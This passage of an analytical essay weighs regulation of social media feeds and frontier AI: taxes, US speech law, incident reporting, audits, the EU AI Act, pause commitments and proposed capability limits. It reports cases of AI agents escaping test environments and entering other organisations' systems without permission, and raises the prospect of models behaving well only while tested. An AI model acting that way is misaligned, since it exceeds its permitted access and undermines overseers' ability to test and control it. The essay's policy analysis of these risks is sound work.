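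Decentralised networks grew in waves as people left X, but they have not yet reached mainstream adoption, according to Légitime and Suresh (2026) in *The Activist's Guide to the Decentralized Social Universe*. Jiahui He and colleagues tracked about 136,000 people who moved from Twitter to Mastodon in late 2022. On average, only about 6% of the accounts each person followed had moved too. Although Mastodon was open, migrants had to leave most of their contacts behind because Twitter was not. Meta's Threads, by contrast, let people sign up with their Instagram accounts and follow the same people again. It gained 100 million users in five days in 2023. Many soon stopped using it, but the episode suggests that a network is much easier to start when people can bring their contacts.

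Interoperability can create privacy and moderation problems. Facebook once let outside apps collect data about their users' friends, which is how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on up to 87 million people. Platforms also find it harder to remove spam and abuse that comes from servers they don't run.

More competition might not end a product market trap either, because someone who is trapped wants less social media in her life, not more companies to choose from. If Instagram split into three apps that all worked together, the student from the earlier example would miss just as much by staying off all three. Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that a more fragmented market would reduce the trap. Breaking up large platforms also may not be possible, because an American court rejected the government's case against Meta in November 2025, partly on the grounds that TikTok and YouTube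 now compete with it.

Interoperability could also help her by making it less unpleasant to join. She loses 10 points by joining because she dislikes the app. If another company could show her friends' messages and invitations in a plain list with no recommended videos, she might lose only 3. That depends on a company offering such an app and on Instagram having to supply the posts. If every connected service used engagement-based ranking, she would gain nothing.

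### A tax on social media

A corrective tax discourages something that harms other people by raising its price. A tax on social media is harder to design than a tax on pollution, because each user makes the service better for other users but leaves non-users worse off. The invented example below has three groups of students. If a share X of all students use the app, each non-user loses 16X points, as in the earlier example. Using the app is worth 5 + 4X points to its fans and −12 + 4X points to reluctant users. The third group dislikes it too much ever to join.

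| Group | Share of students | No tax | Tax of 5 points | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans, who keep using it | 50% | 8.2 | 2.0 | −6.2 |
| Reluctant users, who quit | 30% | −8.8 | −8.0 | +0.8 |
| Non-users | 20% | −12.8 | −8.0 | +4.8 |

The tax reduces use from 80% of students to 50%. Non-users gain because they miss less. The fans lose 5 points in tax and another 1.2 because fewer people are on the app. Before the revenue is spent, the average student is 1.9 points worse off. The revenue comes to 2.5 points per student, so returning it to the students makes them 0.6 points better off on average, but the fans still lose.

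A tax can leave people who quit better or worse off. If the reluctant users had liked the app two points more, only a tax above 6 would have made them quit, and they would have ended up 1.2 points worse off than before. Bursztyn and colleagues reach the same general conclusions and add that a tax might also help addicted users, some of whom could gain from using the app less without quitting.

In this example the tax could be temporary. With only half the students on the app, a reluctant user would get −10 by rejoining and −8 by staying out, so she would stay out even after the tax ended. Real students might not be so neatly divided, but a temporary tax is worth testing because it would cost the people who like the app much less than a permanent one.

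Bursztyn and colleagues think that some tax would improve well-being among the students they studied, but they do not propose a rate for the public. A platform could pay the tax itself and hide it from users, or give users rewards that cancel it out. A bill by the American congressman Jake Auchincloss would tax the companies, mainly to fund education and wellness programmes. If such a tax took a share of advertising revenue, each extra minute of scrolling would earn the platform less, but users would pay nothing and so might not change their habits.

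Uganda offers the clearest real example of a tax on social media use, and it is discouraging. In July 2018 the government began charging people 200 shillings, about five US cents, for each day they used services such as Facebook, WhatsApp and Twitter. President Museveni had complained about online gossip, and the tax had little to do with users' well-being. Levi Boxell and Zachary Steinert-Threlkeld estimate that it cut the number of Twitter users by 13%, with larger effects on poorer people, while protests increased by 47%. The government replaced it with a tax on internet data in 2021. A tax does reduce use, but a daily charge falls hardest on the poor.

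### Free speech in American law

In the United States, a law that requires platforms to change their feeds may violate the First Amendment, which protects companies' speech as well as individuals'. If a rule depends on what a post says, courts require the government to show that the rule is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest, and the government usually fails. A rule that applies regardless of content only has to serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

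In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. The majority did not decide whether this also holds for algorithms that respond only to how users behave. Engagement-based ranking is arguably close to such an algorithm, although most platforms also apply their own rules about acceptable content.

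Lower courts have begun to decide which platform rules are allowed. In September 2025 a federal appeals court mostly rejected a challenge to a California law that stops platforms from giving minors feeds based on their personal data without a parent's consent. But it blocked a part of the law that required platforms to hide like counts from minors by default, because that rule singled out a particular kind of content. Meta later accepted a similar rule in its settlement with the states.

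A ban on autoplay regulates design and applies to every video, whatever it is about, so it has a reasonable chance of surviving in court. A rule that platforms must show fewer hostile political posts regulates content and would almost certainly fail, even though moving such posts down the feed was the change that reduced dislike of the other party on X. The EU's two cases against TikTok differ in the same way, since the first is about infinite scroll and the second depends on the feed containing videos about sadness and body image.

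Even the first step of the European cycle might be unlawful in the United States. In 2024 the same appeals court blocked California laws that required companies to report on how they handle hate speech and similar content, and on the risk that children would see harmful content. It held that the state was probably forcing companies to speak on controversial subjects. A law that required only figures, such as the results of holdout experiments, might have a better chance in court.

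If a company argues that its feed is its own speech, the feed may lose the protection that Section 230 gives platforms for users' posts. Another appeals court used this reasoning in 2024 to let a mother sue TikTok after its algorithm showed her ten-year-old daughter a video of a dangerous "challenge" and the girl died copying it.

### The risk that governments misuse these powers

A government that wanted to weaken its critics could use a power to change what billions of people see. The American government describes EU enforcement as censorship and has threatened tariffs over it, according to PPC Land. In December 2025 it barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who helped create the DSA, from entering the country. But it has an interest in protecting American companies, and the main design cases concern scrolling and recommendations, not political opinions.

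The worry is still reasonable. In August 2024, shortly before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X, Breton wrote to remind Musk of his duties under the DSA. The Commission said that Breton had not cleared the letter with his colleagues, and he left office the following month. A less restrained government could make much more effective use of a vague duty to reduce "risks to civic discourse", since a platform that fears a fine of 6% of its turnover may remove lawful posts without being ordered to.

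The Commission investigates platforms, decides whether they have broken the law and sets the fine, although the courts can overturn its decisions. It is also a political body that proposes legislation. An independent agency could assess the evidence in platform cases, as in the successful programmes that McCray and colleagues studied.

Narrow rules also limit abuse of power. An official who can only require autoplay to be off by default has little power over political debate. But a company can replace autoplay with something equally absorbing that the rule does not mention, so narrow rules need revising more often. Whoever revises them gains some of the discretion that the narrow rules were meant to remove. Public data and a right of appeal make that discretion easier to tolerate, as does restricting quick revisions to design features and leaving any rule about the content of posts to an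 elected legislature.

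## Adaptive rules for AI

The EU began enforcing rules on social media feeds about two decades after Facebook launched. Governments have moved sooner on AI, and their first laws provide for monitoring, audits and revision. But some of these steps are much slower than the pace at which the technology changes, and no law or agreement yet binds all the leading developers to the same limits.

### Whether AI repeats the pattern

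People who disagree about AI regulation often cite the same history. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) points out that opponents of regulation credit the light rules of the 1990s with creating the online economy, while supporters blame weak regulation of social media for damage to mental health and democracy.

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, makes the best-known argument that AI will repeat the pattern. In *Tristan Harris on How AI Worsens Ills Caused by Social Media*, Harris (2024) argues that people can predict a technology's effects before they appear by looking at the incentives of the companies that make it. Social media companies earned more by holding people's attention. AI companies gain by being first to market, so they release products before making them safe. Harris wants the law to make AI companies pay for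 the harm they cause.

This would be a way around the information problem, since incentives are visible early. But incentives are a better guide to what companies will do than to how society will change. Someone who knew in 2006 that Facebook would compete for attention could have predicted that people would spend hours on it, but not whether this would make them hate the other political party. Researchers still dispute whether it did. AI companies also have different incentives from social media companies, because they earn much of their money from subscriptions and business customers, although OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026.

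Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, argue that AI raises choices about legal responsibility, privacy, taxes and non-commercial alternatives that societies also faced when social media was new, and got wrong. They worry about lock-in, because an assistant that has learned about someone's work, health and family over several years is hard to replace. They suggest that regulators could require companies to let users take this information elsewhere. Such a rule should work better for AI than it has for social media, because people can move their history to a new assistant without needing anyone else to move.

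AI is also harder to regulate than social media because it is changing faster and has far more uses. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index, which combines many tests of ability, grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. The same model can tutor a child, write software and look for flaws in a bank's computers, so no single regulator or measure covers all its effects.

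People discussed many of AI's possible harms before they happened, which was much less true of social media. In 2023, leading scientists and executives signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. But early warnings did not settle what to do. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, recalls in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that it was hard to design the right policies when AI's most radical effects had not appeared and nobody knew what form they would take. The difficulty he describes is Collingridge's information problem.

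The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, which would leave more time for correction. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt those products. Models may improve every few months, but hospitals and factories take years to reorganise their work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity because they had to change their layout and how people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient to mistakes than restrict who can build powerful models.

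Slow adoption would help, but it doesn't guarantee correction. Cars and leaded petrol spread over decades, and governments still acted late. Slow adoption also gives little protection against harms that don't require many users, including those that occur during testing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during tests. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents.

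Different uses of AI are therefore at different stages of Collingridge's dilemma. Sanders and Schneier say about half of Americans use AI daily, so it is already late to decide how chatbots should enter schools and homes. But it is still fairly early to decide how much freedom companies should give AI systems that act on their own.

### Monitoring, audits and the power to intervene

Incident reports are the main form of monitoring that American states require. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, which came into force in January 2026, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours.

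California's definition of an incident is narrow. It includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, but it might not include a model breaking into another company's computers without hurting anyone. That would exclude some of the near misses that regulators could learn from before serious harm occurs. Incident reports also can't reveal a slow systemic effect. If chatbots gradually made students worse at writing, no single event would require a company to file a report.

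Outside evaluators can look for problems that companies don't report, but so far they depend on the companies' cooperation. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the independent research group METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed evidence, but readers still can't check those findings.

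Illinois will require large AI developers to have independent audits every year from 2028. These audits may have the same weakness as the DSA's, because a company could pass by following its own safety plan even if the plan is weak.

The European Commission has the strongest powers to intervene. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents in which their AI systems escaped from tests. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption means the Commission has no power over such testing. If they are right, the EU cannot act against an experiment that goes wrong before there is a product.

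The EU's AI Act also provides for its own revision. Each year the Commission must consider whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, and it must review the whole act by August 2029 and every four years after that. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, note that the act will be hard to amend, but that the Commission can change some important provisions without a new law. The act doesn't specify what evidence should lead to a change. Kolt and colleagues see some advantage in this, because nobody can list every future development, but the lack of criteria also makes it harder to tell whether a revision followed the evidence.

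In its first major revision of the rules, the EU postponed most duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. One reason was that the technical standards companies needed were late. Companies can't easily comply without them, so the delay was defensible. But the EU loosened the rules before they had produced any results, and not in response to evidence about harm. That kind of revision counts against the claim that the rules are adaptive.

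Making a rule easy for one official to revise also makes it easy for a successor to abolish. In the United States, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety in January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued.

### How these intervals compare with model releases

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and the more capable Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November. Suppose a leading company releases a major model every two months.

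| Step | Rule | Time | Releases by one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | New York incident report | 72 hours | 0.05 |
| Monitoring | California incident report | 15 days | 0.25 |
| Review | Illinois audit | 1 year | 6 |
| Revision | EU check of banned and high-risk uses | 1 year | 6 |
| Revision | Postponement of EU high-risk duties | 16 months | 8 |
| Revision | Full review of the EU AI Act | 4 years | 24 |

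Incident reports are fast enough to reach officials before the next model is released, although the officials then have to act. A yearly audit is too slow to judge individual models, since a company could release six more before the audit takes place. It may still be fast enough to check things that change slowly, such as whether a company protects its models from theft and listens to its safety staff. Legislators could fix much of the problem by requiring an extra audit when a model is clearly more capable than the last one audited.

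A four-year review is suitable for deciding which authority should be in charge, but much too slow for revising a list of dangerous abilities or the threshold that determines which models the law covers.

Counting releases is a crude test because some new models are only slightly better than the last. It can also make the rules look faster than they are, because companies use models internally before releasing them. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research that makes later models more capable. If something went wrong on the first day of that wait, California's 15-day deadline would pass after the wait ended, while New York's would leave 11 days to respond.

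Passing a law is one of the slower steps. Illinois adopted its audit law in July 2026, at least 17 months before the first audit. Legislatures would probably do better to decide who has authority and within what limits, and let a regulator change the technical details.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

Liability, the remedy Harris proposes, already has some test cases. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI over his suicide. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month, and in November Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters.

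These changes came roughly three years after ChatGPT launched, while Meta's settlement with the states came 16 years after Instagram launched. Lawsuits may not be the only cause, because politicians and regulators were pressing the companies too. Section 230 also gives chatbot makers a weaker defence than it gives social media companies, because a chatbot writes its own replies. In May 2025 the judge in the Florida case let most of it proceed and said she was not yet prepared to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google, which the mother had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026.

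Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states did so in October, alleging that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

Liability works best when the victim is identifiable and the company can pay. It does little about systemic effects, for the same reasons as in the social media cases. It also deters disasters too weakly, because a company worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it. After a large enough disaster, there might also be no working court to hear the claim.

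### Pausing alone and agreeing on limits

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. Social media companies describe the same competitive trap, and it is just as hard to tell how much of Anthropic's argument is an excuse.

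Companies sometimes delay work voluntarily. According to Lotz, Amodei said in November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they behave as their developers intend. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after one of its AI agents escaped from a closed test environment.

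These delays are evidence that competition doesn't prevent all restraint. But they were short, and each company decided for itself when to resume. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a 12-week lead would lose half of it in one such delay.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that good practices can still spread without a law, because talented recruits prefer responsible companies and competitors then copy them. Anthropic, for example, agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and six companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that endorsed something similar. The accord calls for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Mascellino notes that it creates no new legal duties, although President Trump called it morally binding.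 Voluntary imitation probably works best for practices that are cheap or help with recruitment. It is less likely to make a company give up its lead, and Amodei now wants legislation.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but asks why the industry should set its own pace, pointing out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A slowdown designed by the leaders could protect them from newcomers. This is a good reason to let someone else write the rules, but it doesn't justify continuing to race.

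On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model's loss on each word fragment is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the fragment that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports some of the losses OpenAI measured on its own private code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability that models assigned to the correct fragment rose only from 37% to 47%. A small change in loss can therefore accompany a very large change in what models can do.

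On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The proposal is collective and adaptive, but Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

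### What a limit would have to measure and enforce

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

One drawback is that each company measures loss on its own code. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, but one tests its model on repetitive code, which is easier to predict. That company will report a lower loss and reach a common limit first. An agreement would therefore need a shared test, which an outside body would have to keep secret so that companies could not train on it.

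Another drawback is that loss covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The Rupture Brief reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an ability index. A limit on loss would not distinguish between them. Kaplan warns that it would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning instead, which "may be a more dangerous path".

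An agreement would therefore also have to test finished models and track how companies use them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how companies divide their computing power. Even these measures may not last. In the full title of their report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

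Enforcement is harder than measurement, because a company can benefit from a forbidden model without releasing it, for example by using it to design the next one. Inspectors would therefore need to know about training runs as well as products. The largest runs need many thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could compare a company's chips and electricity use with the training it reports, much as scientists used air measurements to detect unreported CFC-11. This check would become less reliable as developers learned to train equally capable models with fewer chips.

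Someone would also have to punish violations. Competition law makes it risky for the companies to enforce the limits themselves, so governments would have to approve the limits and preferably make them binding. As in earlier corrections, obligations could tighten as rivals join, like Meta's, and governments could change the limits without a new treaty, as they do through the Montreal Protocol's adjustments.

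Foreign developers are the largest gap in any rules the United States adopts alone. Amodei wants the United States to try to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips. A limit on American companies alone could still be useful while they were ahead, but it would lose its purpose once foreign developers caught up.

### Rules for sudden change

Adaptive rules are usually designed for problems that grow slowly enough for people to notice and respond. Kolt and colleagues apply complexity theory, the study of systems with many interacting parts, to AI. In such systems, which include power grids and financial markets, a small failure can spread quickly. They note that a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls predictably as developers add data and computing power, but that particular abilities can appear suddenly. A company could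 therefore predict when its model would reach an agreed limit on loss, but not what the model would then be able to do.

They conclude that regulators should be able to act early and on a large scale, keep adapting, and accept weaker evidence when harm could spread exponentially. In such cases, the damage from delay multiplies, while the damage from acting early often only adds up.

For example, suppose hackers have broken into 100 companies, perhaps by using a feature of a popular AI system. Investigators need ten weeks to find out whether the feature is responsible. Switching it off for those ten weeks would do as much harm to its users as 10,000 break-ins would do to companies, or 1,000 break-ins a week.

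| If the feature is responsible | Extra break-ins after ten weeks | Switch it off now? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 more break-ins each week | 1,000 | No |
| Break-ins double each week | 102,300 | Yes, if the chance that it is responsible is above about 10% |

When growth is steady, waiting is the better choice even if the feature is certainly responsible. But when the numbers keep doubling, a regulator should act even though the feature is probably not responsible. In practice, the two cases are hard to tell apart in the first few weeks, when the numbers look similar. Exponential growth also stops eventually, so a regulator who assumed it would continue could badly overreact.

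Officials may not have time to deliberate. American stock exchanges therefore decide on their response in advance. For most of the trading day, trading stops automatically for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7%. An AI law could similarly require a company to immediately suspend any system that gained access to outside computers without permission, and let the regulator decide afterwards when the system could restart. Kolt and colleagues think automated monitoring may also be necessary, despite its faults, because people can't check so many systems by hand. The rules would then depend partly on AI systems supervising other AI systems, and the supervisors could have the same weaknesses as the systems they check.

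Companies also adapt to rules. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) describes an imagined employer that replaces one regulated hiring system with several smaller tools, none of which counts as high-risk. Every tool passes its checks, but together they discriminate as before. The example doesn't show that such evasion happens often, but Kaplan's warning about reinforcement learning describes the same kind. A review that checked only whether companies had obeyed the limit on loss would miss it. Paz wants regulators to treat each rule as provisional, measure its effect on the whole system and be ready to reverse it.

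### Errors that cannot be undone

The most serious objection to adaptive rules for AI is that trial and error works only if people survive their errors. Governments strengthened the Montreal Protocol after finding that its first targets were too weak, but they could not revise a rule on AI after losing control of a system more capable than they were.

Experience can also be falsely reassuring. Suppose each new model has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible disaster. Over 24 releases, which is how many a company might make between full reviews of the EU's AI Act, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21%. There is a 79% chance that nothing happens, in which case reviewers would see a perfect record and might well relax the rules, though the danger had not changed. The 1% is invented, and part of the problem is that nobody knows the true figure.

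This objection is correct about rules that change only after harm. But regulators can also learn from failures that stop short of disaster, as aviation investigators do. The AI systems that escaped from tests did limited damage and revealed real weaknesses, which is a strong reason to make companies report near misses as well as injuries. Such reporting doesn't fully answer the objection, because a capable system might behave well in small tests and fail only when it had more power, or might recognise that it was in a test.

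Altman and Brockman propose another kind of adaptive rule, one that starts strict and loosens as evidence of safety arrives. Leaded petrol, by contrast, stayed on sale until critics could prove harm. With a rule that starts strict, the first error would more likely be an unnecessary delay than a disaster.

Delay also does irreversible harm. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI could bring such cures sooner, an unnecessary pause would lead to deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor add that limiting powerful AI to a few developers could make society more fragile. These are reasons to keep strict rules narrow and to review them often. But a government can still change course after being too cautious, which it can't do once it has lost control.

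The burden of proof should therefore depend on whether a step can be reversed. A company that runs a model on its own computers can usually withdraw it within hours, so a regulator could allow its release on fairly modest evidence of safety and monitor its effects. If the company instead publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, other people will make copies that nobody can recall. The regulator should require stronger evidence before that kind of release, even if the model is the same.
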